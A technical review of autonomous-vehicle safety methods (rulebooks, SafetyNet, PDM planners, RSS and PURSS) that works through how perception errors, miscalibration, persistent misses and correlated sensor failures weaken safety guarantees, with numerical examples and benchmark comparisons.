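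Another experiment made collision unavoidable. In the planner's model of the scene, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, which gave it more room to slow down before impact. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

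Ranking collisions by fault captures the part of RSS about blame, but it includes no safe distance and no proof that a car following the ranking avoids causing a crash. Censi and colleagues therefore go too far when they say it fully captures the idea of RSS. They prove that certain changes to a rulebook, such as adding a new rule below all the others, never reverse its existing preferences. This is useful when a company adapts one rulebook to several countries.

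In 2019, nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They thought governments should rank the rules on safety and liability. A rulebook, which is a ranked set of rules, scores the future paths of everyone in the scene, so it depends on prediction as well as perception.

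### SafetyNet, a fallback for a learned planner

In *SafetyNet* (2021), Vitelli, Chang and colleagues at Level 5, a self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet, put a rule-based check behind a neural planner and drove a car using both around San Francisco. The planner had learned from 300 hours of human driving. It took the perceived state, a detailed map and the intended route as input, rather than camera images.

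The fallback layer checks whether the car could physically follow each proposed path, whether the path breaks a traffic rule, for example by running a red light, and whether it comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users. If the path fails any check, the layer generates alternatives that keep to the lane, including an emergency stop, and uses the acceptable one closest to the original.

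Vitelli and colleagues compared the planner with and without this layer in simulations built from recorded drives:

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving too passively | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Collisions fell by 95%, though "collision" here includes coming within five centimetres of another road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road. The layer kept collisions close to zero even when the planner had learned from only five hours of driving. It also caught mistakes such as the neural planner sometimes cutting too close to a bus, apparently because the planner treated all vehicles as about the same size.

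The remaining collision rate is still one every 217 miles. In one failure, the car was already close to the centre line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer had no rule about keeping away from the line and did not fully allow for prediction errors. RSS would have considered the worst case within its limits, whereas SafetyNet mostly checks against the predicted behaviour of other drivers. Vitelli and colleagues describe the layer as guaranteeing safety but give no proof that it prevents collisions.

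On public roads, the car covered just over 150 miles with safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. The layer intervened often, but the distance was too short to show how much it reduced crashes. Even at the simulated collision rate, 150 miles would produce fewer than one collision on average.

The simulations also provide little information about perception errors. The recorded scenes contained the output of the car's own perception system, so any pedestrian the system missed was probably missing from the simulated street. The planner could then drive through that spot without the simulator counting a collision.

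### PDM-Closed and the 2023 nuPlan result

SafetyNet used rules to correct a neural planner, but in 2023 a planner made almost entirely of rules beat the neural ones. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared the two approaches on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Their planner, PDM-Closed, extends the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 for following another car:

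dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap ahead, s* its target gap, a its maximum acceleration, and δ a constant that sets how acceleration decreases near the target speed. The car accelerates when the road is clear and stops accelerating when it reaches its target speed or the gap shrinks to s*.

PDM-Closed builds on this in five steps:

1. It finds a route through the map and takes the centre line of each lane.
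2. It forecasts every other road user by assuming that they keep their current speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 candidate paths, combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane.
4. It simulates each path for four seconds and scores it on traffic rules, progress and comfort.
5. It picks the best, but brakes hard if even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

On 1,118 test scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 when the surrounding cars reacted to it and 93 when they replayed their recorded movements. The best neural planner scored 72 and 73, and the original formula scored 77 and 76. A version called PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. It added a neural network that adjusted only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which raised its score for predicting human driving but did not change how the car drove.

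Dauner and colleagues point out most of the result's limits themselves. The planner's scoring closely resembles the benchmark's, and the planner never changes lanes. The simulator also supplied annotated object positions, with no missed objects, no errors in the car's own location and no mistakes in the map. The neural planners received the same information, so the comparison was fair, but it did not test what any of the planners would do with a real car's estimates of its location and surroundings.

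PDM-Closed also did much worse in unusual situations. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested it on cases such as jaywalkers and overtaking, where its score fell to 42, still the best of any planner tested. With jaywalkers, it did worse than the simple formula it extends. The paper links this to PDM-Closed looking only two seconds ahead when it evaluates speeds.

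### Rule-based planners in tests since 2025

Neural planners have since caught up, even with the same perfect information. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 94.19 on the nuPlan scenarios for a planner that learned by driving in simulated traffic with copies of itself. In the CARLA simulator, the usual rule-based reference is PDM-Lite, which also receives the true state of the scene. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports a neural planner that beats it on Longest6, a set of long routes.

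Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, ran eight planners on one version of CARLA. The rule-based PDM-Lite averaged 72.0 on complete routes, against 53.6 for TF++, the best model using cameras and lidar. In single traffic scenarios, TF++ scored higher, with 55.9 against PDM-Lite's 53.1.

Most of the 18-point gap on complete routes comes from Longest6, one of the four sets, where TF++ scored 2.5 and covered less than 5% of the distance. Without that set, PDM-Lite averages 74.7 and TF++ averages 70.6. TF++'s low score may partly result from moving older software to a newer simulator, so the gap is weak evidence that rule-based planners drive better.

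Among the sensor-based models in that test, InterFuser is closest to the arrangement in a real car. Its network estimates where objects are and what the traffic rules require, and a hand-written safety module uses those estimates. InterFuser scored 25.4 on complete routes. TF++ has no such module and scored twice as much, but the two networks differ in too many ways to tell whether the rules helped.

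On Bench2Drive, another CARLA test, *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports scores of 86.97 for its sensor-based model and 97.02 for PDM-Lite. Bench2Drive's 220 routes are only about 150 metres long, and the model was trained on driving by PDM-Lite, the rule-based planner it is compared with. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that PDM-Lite makes a good teacher because it chooses similar speeds in similar scenes, but that such planners exist only in simulation.

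NAVSIM v2 scores a four-second plan in a recorded real-world scene, then repeats the test from artificially altered views. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) ranked PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that is given the true state of the scene, first with a score of 56.6, just ahead of recent neural models. By October 2026, Xiong and colleagues had reached 59.4 with a planner that had to infer the scene from cameras alone.

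None of these results shows how PDM-Closed or PDM-Lite would score with a real detector. Xiong and colleagues decided against feeding detected objects to their own planner because it had trained on clean data and was sensitive to noise. They report that such a setup did worse than their camera-based model. Their planner was a neural network, so a hand-written one might handle noise better or worse. Running PDM-Lite on a detector's output over the same routes would test this directly.

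The table sets out what each method takes for granted about perception.

| Method | What it needs to know | What it assumes about that information |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Position and speed of each road user, and the road layout | No one is missing, and true values lie within the stated range |
| Control barrier functions | The quantities in h, such as gap and speeds | They are accurate, unless h includes a margin for error |
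| Safety Force Field | Position, speed and shape of each road user | They are accurate enough to show when two cars' stopping paths overlap |
| Simplex | Whatever the monitor and simple controller use | It is correct early enough for the simple controller to recover |
| Rulebooks | Future paths of everyone in the scene | Perception and prediction are both right |
| SafetyNet | Detected objects, traffic lights, a map and predictions | Every relevant object is there, and others move roughly as predicted |
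| PDM-Closed and PDM-Lite | Objects, their movement and a detailed map | All of it is exact, as the simulator ensures |

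## What happens to the proof when perception is wrong?

The RSS proof is about the true gap and speeds. If learned perception gets these wrong, the theorem is still correct, but the car applies it to the wrong situation. The safe-distance formula shows how much each kind of error matters.

### The running example with wrong inputs

In the running example, both cars travel at 25 metres per second and the rear car needs a gap of 61.6 metres. Suppose perception reports 25 metres per second for the front car, but it is doing 20. At that speed it can stop in 25 metres instead of 39.1, so the rear car needs a gap of 75.7 metres. The rule therefore permits a gap 14 metres too short. If the front car then brakes hard, and everything else is as bad as the limits allow, the rear car makes the proper response on time and still hits it at 10.6 metres per second (38 km/h).

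An error in measuring the gap itself changes the safety margin by the same amount. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought that reasonably priced sensors could measure distance to within about 10%, and that an accuracy of 10 centimetres at 150 metres was unrealistic. With a 10% error, a gap measured as 61.6 metres could really be 56 metres, and the same emergency would end in a collision at 6.7 metres per second (24 km/h). Errors in the other direction only make the rear car keep more distance than it needs. If the front car is travelling at 25 metres per second and perception reports 20, the rear car keeps a gap of 75.7 metres when 61.6 would be enough.

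If perception misses the front car, the formula has no input and no rule is triggered. If the front car then brakes to a stop at 8 metres per second squared, a rear car that holds its speed hits it at 90 km/h about four seconds later.

A ghost, or false positive, makes the car brake for an object that isn't there. The safe distance to a stationary object is 100.7 metres, so a stationary ghost 60 metres ahead triggers braking of at least 4 metres per second squared. If the car brakes at 4, a driver following 25 metres behind with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds has to brake at 4.8 to avoid a collision, which is firm but possible. If the car brakes at 8, that driver would have to brake at 11.8, which is beyond most cars.

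A car that misreads a traffic light can be wrong about who has priority. Under RSS, a car without priority must be able to stop before the junction. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with the example's other settings, it must begin responding about 42 metres away. A car that reads its red light as green drives on normally, and if it discovers the mistake 20 metres from the junction, even braking at 8 metres per second squared will not stop it in time. The error also affects pedestrians, because RSS lets a car with a green light assume that someone waiting at the crossing will stay on the pavement. If the car's light is really red, that person may well have a green signal and be about to step out.

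### Dangerous errors and harmless ones

Whether an error is dangerous depends on more than its size. In the table, perception reports 25 metres per second for a car doing 20, as in the case above, and only the true gap changes.

| True gap | Rule applied to the reported speed | Rule applied to the true speed | Result of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | No braking needed | No braking needed | None |
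| 65 m | No braking needed | Must brake | The car doesn't brake when it should |
| 50 m | Must brake | Must brake | The car brakes, but may stop braking too soon |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built this distinction into RSS. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) explain in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* that a safety-critical miss is a situation that is dangerous in reality but not in the perceived state. A safety-critical ghost is the reverse. In the middle row, perception has detected the car ahead, but the error counts as a miss because the rule does not trigger when it should. The definition therefore avoids the need to decide whether a badly placed object is one inaccurate detection or a missed object plus a ghost.

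According to *PURSS* (2020), a proposal for perceptual-uncertainty-aware RSS by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, a perception error creates a risk if RSS permits an action in the perceived road state that it would forbid in the true one. If RSS permits the same actions in both states, the error does not affect safety.

By the test in *PURSS*, a ghost (a detected object that isn't there) on an empty road creates no risk, because braking at 4 metres per second squared is also allowed when nothing is there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count such ghosts as safety-critical. Their choice is better for real traffic, because the *PURSS* test works only if everyone else keeps the RSS distances, and the driver behind may be following too closely.

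In the RSS example, a pedestrian standing on a residential street needs a clear radius of half a metre. If perception mistakes someone shuffling along at 0.1 metres per second for someone standing still, the required radius is wrong by about 10 centimetres. The error is much larger if it mistakes a runner for someone standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a distance of roughly 15 metres for a person running at 10 km/h, although their own formula and parameters give about 5. Either figure is at least ten times the radius for someone standing.

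Neither definition measures how bad an error is. Hoss and colleagues describe an earlier measure by Salay and others, called incurred severity. It compares the worst harm that could follow from the car's action with the worst harm that could follow from the action it would have taken if perception had been right. If a car is less cautious around cyclists than around pedestrians, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist has a positive incurred severity. Calculating it requires knowing how the planner would act in each case. Salay and others had worked it out only for classification errors, not for missed objects or wrong speeds.

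### Scoring perception by its effect on driving

Developers usually compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding many of the labelled objects with few false alarms. This metric gives a parked car behind the self-driving car the same weight as a braking car ahead of it. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion and colleagues (2020) proposed scoring a detector by how much its mistakes change the car's plan.

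They first trained a neural planner on about 1.2 million recorded paths of cars in nuScenes, a public collection of city drives with labelled objects. Given the objects around a car, the planner assigns a probability to each place the car might be over the next few seconds. For each scene, they ran it once with the true objects and once with the detector's, and measured how far apart the two predictions were:

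PKL = Σ D_KL( p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | detected objects) )

Here x is the car's future position, and the sum runs over time steps up to four seconds ahead. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and PKL stands for planning KL-divergence. A perfect detector scores zero, as *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains, and evaluators average the score over all scenes in a dataset.

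Suppose the car can only slow down or hold its speed. Given the true objects, the planner assigns a 90% probability to slowing down. If the detector misses a car ahead, that probability falls to 10%. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car that makes no difference to the plan, the divergence is zero.

Hoss and colleagues report that ranking the entries in the nuScenes detection challenge by PKL instead of mAP would have changed the order significantly, and that PKL matched human judgements of which errors are dangerous better than the challenge's own score did. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) reports that PKL and mAP broadly agreed overall but differed at junctions, at high speed, in dense traffic, in rain and at night. One detector had almost the same mAP when the car was stationary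 (0.49) as when it was creeping forward (0.51), but its PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.35 because its mistakes had begun to affect what the car would do.

PKL measures how much the plan changes, though, not how dangerous the change is. In the simplified example, a ghost that raised the probability of slowing down from 10% to 90% would score 1.76, the same as the missed car. The score also depends on the planner. Philion's planner had no route information, so at a junction it might be unable to determine whether the car was going to turn.

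More recent work avoids the planner and uses geometry to penalize dangerous errors more heavily. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score called Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC). It requires the predicted box to cover the whole real object as seen from the car and, viewed from above, to have a near side no farther away than the object's. The score drops sharply when the box is too far away but only slightly when it is too big or too close. This matches the safe-distance formula, in which only an overestimated gap is dangerous.

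In closed-loop tests, mAP had a correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate of simulated cars. USC and the standard nuScenes detection score each reached 0.81, and the average of the two reached 0.93. USC depends only on the box's position and size, so the speed error in the running example would not affect it.

The same group turned the idea into a training objective. Detectors often learn to maximise the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. Liao and colleagues weight each part of the true box by

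(distance to the centre of the box ÷ distance to that part)^α

so that the near side counts for more. For a four-metre car centred 10 metres ahead and α = 2, the near bumper has a weight of 1.56 and the far one 0.69. Six further rounds of training with this objective raised the combined safety score of one camera-based detector from 64.2 to 65.4 and of another from 64.1 to 64.8, without lowering their mAP. These are small gains.

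The effect on planning looked larger. In SparseDrive, a model whose perception and planning are trained together, the collision rate averaged over ten training runs fell 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%. Standard detection accuracy fell slightly. However, the test was open-loop, and the absolute difference is about three planned paths in ten thousand.

The measure also revealed a weakness that ordinary scores had hidden. Liao and colleagues tested a lidar detector with and without extra roadside sensors. The sensors raised its mAP, as seen from the car, from 57.0 to 67.5. When near-side accuracy counted for more, they raised the score only from 55.1 to 55.8, because the combined system tended to place vehicles slightly too far away.

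### Checking every state that perception considers possible

Better training reduces errors but leaves the rule relying on a single reported value. Salay and colleagues proposed that perception should report a range instead, and that the rule should hold across all of it. PURSS works in three steps:

1. The developer chooses a confidence level, such as 95%. For each quantity, perception reports a range that contains the true value with that probability. For an object's type, it reports a set of possibilities, such as "pedestrian or cyclist".
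2. The safety layer works out which actions RSS permits in every state covered by those ranges, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.
3. If the true state is in the set, the action is safe under RSS. The confidence level is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the action is safe.

Salay and colleagues illustrate the first step with a car moving at 30 metres per second and a standard deviation (a typical error) of 1 metre per second. The range for the car's speed is 29 to 31 at 68% confidence and 28 to 32 at 95%. The table applies the same error to the front car's speed in the running example, assuming normally distributed errors. Only the bottom of the range matters, because a slower front car stops sooner.

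| Range for the front car's speed | Chance that the true speed is in the range | Safe distance | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 25 m/s | Not stated | 61.6 m | about 1,360 |
| 24–26 m/s | 68% | 64.7 m | about 1,300 |
| 23–27 m/s | 95% | 67.6 m | about 1,250 |
| 19–31 m/s | All but about 2 in a billion | 78.1 m | about 1,090 |

Requiring higher confidence always means a longer gap, and speed is only one of the uncertain quantities. Salay and colleagues accept that this caution may limit the car's progress, and they leave the trade-off to future work.

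Uncertainty about what an object is can add more to the required distance. *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, a 2019 talk by Czarnecki, suggests requiring different levels of certainty for different facts. The probability of error might have to be as low as one in a billion when judging whether something is blocking the lane, but only one in ten thousand when judging whether it is a moving vehicle or a fixed object. Until the car is sure that the object is moving, it has to do what is safe for both. In the running example, this means keeping 100.7 metres away instead of 61.6.

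Czarnecki's sample requirements also show how demanding the scheme is. The car must measure the distance to an obstruction to within 5 centimetres, at that one-in-a-billion level, at all times. He does not specify the range at which this applies, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already called 10-centimetre accuracy unrealistic at 150 metres.

A more basic objection to putting probabilities into RSS is that doing so could remove much of the benefit of having a proof. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), which applies RSS to variable road conditions, avoids feeding statistical distributions through the equations for this reason. PURSS partly meets the objection because its rule still gives a definite answer for a given set of states, and the probability applies only to whether the set contains the true state. The original rule also depends on perception being right, but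 it uses a single value and gives no probability that the value is correct.

Safety filters that allow for uncertain position estimates can also be so cautious that a vehicle deadlocks in a narrow passage even when a safe path exists (van Dolderen, 2025, *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*). Czarnecki reported a milder form of this problem in cars using RSS, which merged more conservatively than people do.

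### When the network is confident and wrong

PURSS depends on perception estimating its own uncertainty correctly. Suppose the network estimates the front car's speed at 25 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1, but the true speed is 20. The 95% range goes down only to 23. The rule then requires a gap of 67.6 metres, which is 8 metres too short, and the worst-case collision happens at 8 metres per second (29 km/h), compared with 10.6 without the range. The true speed is five standard deviations from the estimate, which would be extremely rare if the uncertainty were estimated correctly.

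Salay and colleagues state that networks can report their own uncertainty as long as they are calibrated. A detector is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Hoss and colleagues describe the usual check, which groups detections by confidence. If pedestrians are present in only 70% of the cases where a detector reports 80% to 90% confidence, it is overconfident.

This check is an average, so it can hide conditions where the detector is much less reliable. Suppose a detector always reports 95% confidence and is right 99% of the time in clear weather but 60% of the time in fog. If one report in ten comes from fog, the detector is right about 95% of the time overall and looks well calibrated, even though its 95% range fails four times in ten in fog. The remaining error rate, a more direct measure, is the share of results that are both confident and wrong, but it too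 covers only the situations in the test data.

Confidently missing a car is worse than misjudging its speed because there is no range of speeds to widen. If the network gives almost no probability to a car being ahead, the road is empty in every state the rule considers, so the rule permits accelerating. Czarnecki and Salay suggest monitoring for inputs that differ from the training data, for example with a network that learns to reconstruct familiar images and reconstructs unfamiliar ones poorly. In his 2019 talk, Czarnecki judged such detection far from useful in practice and thought that machine learning could not yet reach the certainty that collision avoidance needs.

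Newer methods try to set the width of the range from data instead of relying on the network's own estimate. Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu (2026), in *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception*, use conformal prediction, which adjusts the range until it covers the right answer at the required rate on a separate set of labelled examples. They point out that earlier uncertainty-aware perception lacked guarantees for a finite number of examples. But the guarantee from conformal prediction normally holds only if new situations come from the same mix as the examples, so it can still fail with an unfamiliar object or unusual weather.

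### Errors that last and objects recognised late

PURSS and the definitions of dangerous errors apply to one moment at a time, but how long an error lasts can matter more than how often errors happen. For example, two detectors might each process ten frames per second and miss the car ahead in 1% of them. If one misses single frames spread evenly over the drive, while the other misses ten in a row every 100 seconds, the second leaves the self-driving car unable to detect the vehicle ahead for a full second at a time.

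In RSS terms, a missed detection at the wrong moment lengthens the response time ρ. Hasuo counts ρ from the moment the front car starts braking, so it has to include delays in recognition, computing and the brakes. The table shows what happens in the running example when recognition takes longer than the 0.5 seconds allows and the rear car starts exactly 61.6 metres behind.

| Extra delay | Safe distance with the longer ρ | Speed at impact if the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² until it responds | Speed at impact if it holds its speed until it responds |
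|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 66.3 m | 22 km/h | No collision |
| 0.5 s | 85.4 m | 50 km/h | 16 km/h |
| 1 s | 110.6 m | 71 km/h | 39 km/h |

The safe distance allows for the rear car accelerating before it responds. If the car holds its speed instead, it can tolerate about 0.4 seconds of extra delay, so isolated missed frames are mostly harmless. A one-second miss is dangerous whether the car accelerates or holds its speed.

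Long misses happen partly because the conditions that cause an error, such as low sun, a partly hidden vehicle or an unusual load on a trailer, usually last from one frame to the next, so one missed frame makes another more likely. This also undermines any attempt to turn a confidence level into a failure rate. A car that checks its rules every 100 milliseconds makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each check had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of a wrong range, failures would come about once in 28,000 hours. If errors occurred at the same rate per check but persisted, there would be fewer separate failures, but each would last longer and be more likely to end in a crash.

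Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their definition of acceptable sensing for comfort. It requires that errors seldom make the chosen manoeuvre much worse, and it applies to each moment separately. They called an extension to several frames conceptually straightforward but left it out. In 2021, Hoss and colleagues knew of no version of the safety-critical miss that covered several time steps, and no demonstration of it on real data. Some tracking scores do account for time by counting the objects that the system followed for more than 80% of the time they were present. An object present for ten seconds could pass that test and still go untracked for nearly two seconds in a row.

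Recognition takes time even when nothing has gone wrong. If the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and speed estimates have a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, its speed takes about a quarter of a second, half of the allowed response time, to drop by two standard deviations. For an object that comes out from behind a lorry, RSS requires a response from the moment nothing blocks the view, but the network may need several frames to recognise it. Tracking software often waits for a few consecutive detections, to filter out false ones, before it reports a new object. Waiting for three frames instead of one adds 0.2 seconds and raises the safe distance to 71 metres.

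Different facts also become certain at different times, as Czarnecki notes. The car may detect an object before it can identify it or estimate its speed. Developers can allow for these delays by choosing a longer response time ρ, which adds nearly five metres to the required gap for each tenth of a second at this speed. That works only if they can put an upper limit on how long recognition will take, and there is no such limit if the network never recognises the object.

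## Can redundant sensors make perception reliable enough?

When one network fails to recognise the car ahead, another that uses a different sensor may still detect it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues relied on this to deal with perception errors, and argued that it would also let developers demonstrate a very low failure rate with a feasible amount of testing. Both claims depend on how often the sensors fail together.

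### From a billion hours to a hundred thousand

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the human rate of about one fatal crash per million hours of driving (10⁻⁶ per hour). German roads are somewhat safer. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) count one death per 250 million kilometres there in 2019, or one per 2.5 to 5 million hours at 50 to 100 km/h.

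The RSS paper assumes that society will accept self-driving cars only if they are a thousand times safer than human drivers, which gives a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of driving. This target is a guess about what the public will tolerate, based on comparisons with air bags and with aviation, where the paper gives 10⁻⁹ as the chance that a wing falls off in flight.

Showing this by driving would take too long. A car that has one fatal crash per billion hours on average still has a 37% chance of completing a billion hours without one. For 95% confidence, it would need to drive about three billion hours without a fatal crash. Even one billion hours is 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. The count would also have to start again after a change to the planning software.

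Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed three sensing subsystems, built separately on different technologies. Each decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority, so the vote is wrong only if at least two subsystems are wrong. Suppose each misses a danger with probability at most p, and any two miss it together with probability at most c × p². If c is 1, joint misses are no more common than they would be if the subsystems failed independently, and a larger c allows for some correlation. There are three pairs, so the vote misses a danger with probability at most 3cp². The same bound applies to ghosts, which are dangers reported where none exist, so the total probability of error is at most 6cp².

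With c = 1, the 10⁻⁹ target allows each subsystem to fail about once in 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that this requires around 10⁵ hours of recordings, which engineers can rerun after every update to the sensing software. That much data is available, since Mobileye (2022) said it was processing 500,000 hours of recorded driving a month.

The target becomes stricter during the argument, moving from a rate of fatal crashes to a rate of crashes that the car causes, and then to a rate of dangerous sensing mistakes. Most crashes kill nobody, and a dangerous mistake need not lead to a crash. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a paper on mean time between failures with Mobileye co-authors, similarly finds that perception errors cause collisions only in critical situations. It estimates from German motorway data that a car needs a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵ to average a million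 hours between collisions. A car could therefore miss the 10⁻⁹ target for sensing and still be safer than human drivers.

### "Probably approximately correct" sensing

The vote is meant for missed dangers and ghosts. For ordinary measurement errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues borrowed the term "probably approximately correct" (PAC) from machine-learning theory. Let Q(s, a) be the planner's score for manoeuvre a in the true situation s, let π(s) be the manoeuvre with the best score, and let ŝ be the perceived state. Sensing is good enough if

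Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. In other words, the manoeuvre that the car chooses from its perceived state must nearly always be almost as good as the best one.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and slowing gently would score 0.90 while holding speed would score 0.87. If a small error makes the planner hold its speed, the loss is 0.03, which a developer who set ε at 0.05 would accept. Developers can set several limits, for example allowing a loss above 0.05 once in a hundred decisions and a loss above 0.5 once in a million.

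The definition also gives engineers an accuracy requirement. If the score never changes by more than L times the largest measurement error, keeping that error below ε/L with probability 1 − δ satisfies the definition. With ε = 0.05 and L = 0.5, the car can tolerate a 10% error in distance. But if the score drops sharply where a manoeuvre becomes dangerous, L would have to be very large, and almost no error would be acceptable.

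PAC sensing is a standard for comfort, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues link it to safety. They argue that a comfortable car usually stays well away from the RSS limits, so reasonable measurement errors seldom matter. Redundancy has to handle the larger errors.

### How a few shared failures change the result

Suppose two subsystems each fail once in 30,000 hours. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in a given hour is about 10⁻⁹. The table shows what happens if they share some failures.

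| Share of each subsystem's failures that the other has too | Joint failures per hour | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| Only by chance (independent) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 900 million hours |
| 0.1% | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 29 million hours |
| 1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 million hours |
| 10% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 300,000 hours |
| 60% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 50,000 hours |

If the sensors share 1% of their failures, joint failures are 300 times more common than they would be if failures were independent, so c is 300 instead of 1. That puts the 10⁻⁹ claim out of reach. Joint failures would still be a third as common as fatal crashes by human drivers, so they would cause fewer fatal crashes than human drivers do even if every one of them killed somebody. If the sensors shared 10% of their failures, joint failures would be about three times as common as fatal crashes by human drivers, and the comparison would depend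 on how many of the failures were fatal.

Gottschalk and colleagues describe the same effect using a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for identical ones:

p_system ≈ ρp + p²

When two perception systems each have a tiny probability of failing, most of their joint failures come from the correlation ρ between their failures, unless ρ is tiny too. By one estimate, testing a single system directly against human safety would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent systems would reduce this to about 52 million, but with ρ = 0.01 it would still take about 37 billion.

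### What camera, radar and lidar have in common

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave reasons to expect different sensors' errors to be nearly independent, but did not measure whether they are. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras do worse in bad weather but don't have that problem with metal. The researchers expected fog, heavy rain and snow to make cameras miss objects and to make lidar report ghosts, or objects that aren't there, because of particles in the air. They counted misses and ghosts separately, so these would not be shared failures. They also expected the lidar's ghosts to make the car slow down in thick fog.

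*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts the assumption that sensors fail independently as a reasonable approximation in some conditions, such as when direct sunlight blinds a camera while the radar still measures distance. The approximation is worse for software faults that delay or freeze the data before the system combines it. It also fails when calibration is wrong, because the sensors' positions no longer line up even though each sensor seems healthy.

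Bad weather can make subsystems fail at the same time, even if nothing else does. Suppose two subsystems each have half their failures in the 1% of hours with the worst weather. In those hours, each fails at 50 times its average rate. Even if the two fail independently in any given weather, they fail together about 25 times as often as the product of their average failure rates suggests. Adding a third sensor and taking a majority vote may not help, because a camera and a lidar that both miss a pedestrian in heavy snow will outvote a radar that detects the pedestrian.

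Some tasks have less redundancy than the number of sensors suggests. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the abilities and failure conditions it covers. A car with five lidars and one camera has only one sensor that can read the colour of a traffic light.

Networks can also make the same mistakes because they learned from similar examples. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs, and found a correlation of 0.57 to 0.74 between the two networks' errors. Giving each network different training images reduced the correlation most, from 0.71 to 0.58 on the letters, while changing the network's design made little difference. An added training objective could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate.

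The correlation was close to 1 on images where the networks were most confident, which is where it would be most dangerous in a car. Mislabelled test images may explain part of this, since two good networks would both disagree with a wrong label. In another experiment, Gottschalk and colleagues gave networks views of three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors. This lowered the correlation more effectively, but not enough to save as much test data as independence would. They caution that the results do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ much more than two views of a digit do.

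Shared training labels could also lead camera and lidar networks to make the same mistakes. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe how Mobileye labels recordings automatically, using software that can look ahead in the recording and, in some cases, a powerful lidar. If both networks learned from labels that left out the same unusual object, both could learn to ignore it.

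### Checking independence takes as much data as it saves

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that lidar and radar failures would be as independent as Mobileye assumed, according to an article on MacSurfer. He wanted someone to demonstrate that independence in practice.

Proving that redundant perception subsystems fail independently takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. To show with 95% confidence that two subsystems share less than 1% of their failures, engineers would need to see one fail about 300 times without the other failing at the same time. At one failure per 30,000 hours, that takes nine million hours. To show that the two fail together no more often than chance would produce, engineers would need about 90,000 such failures, or 2.7 billion hours. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different calculation.

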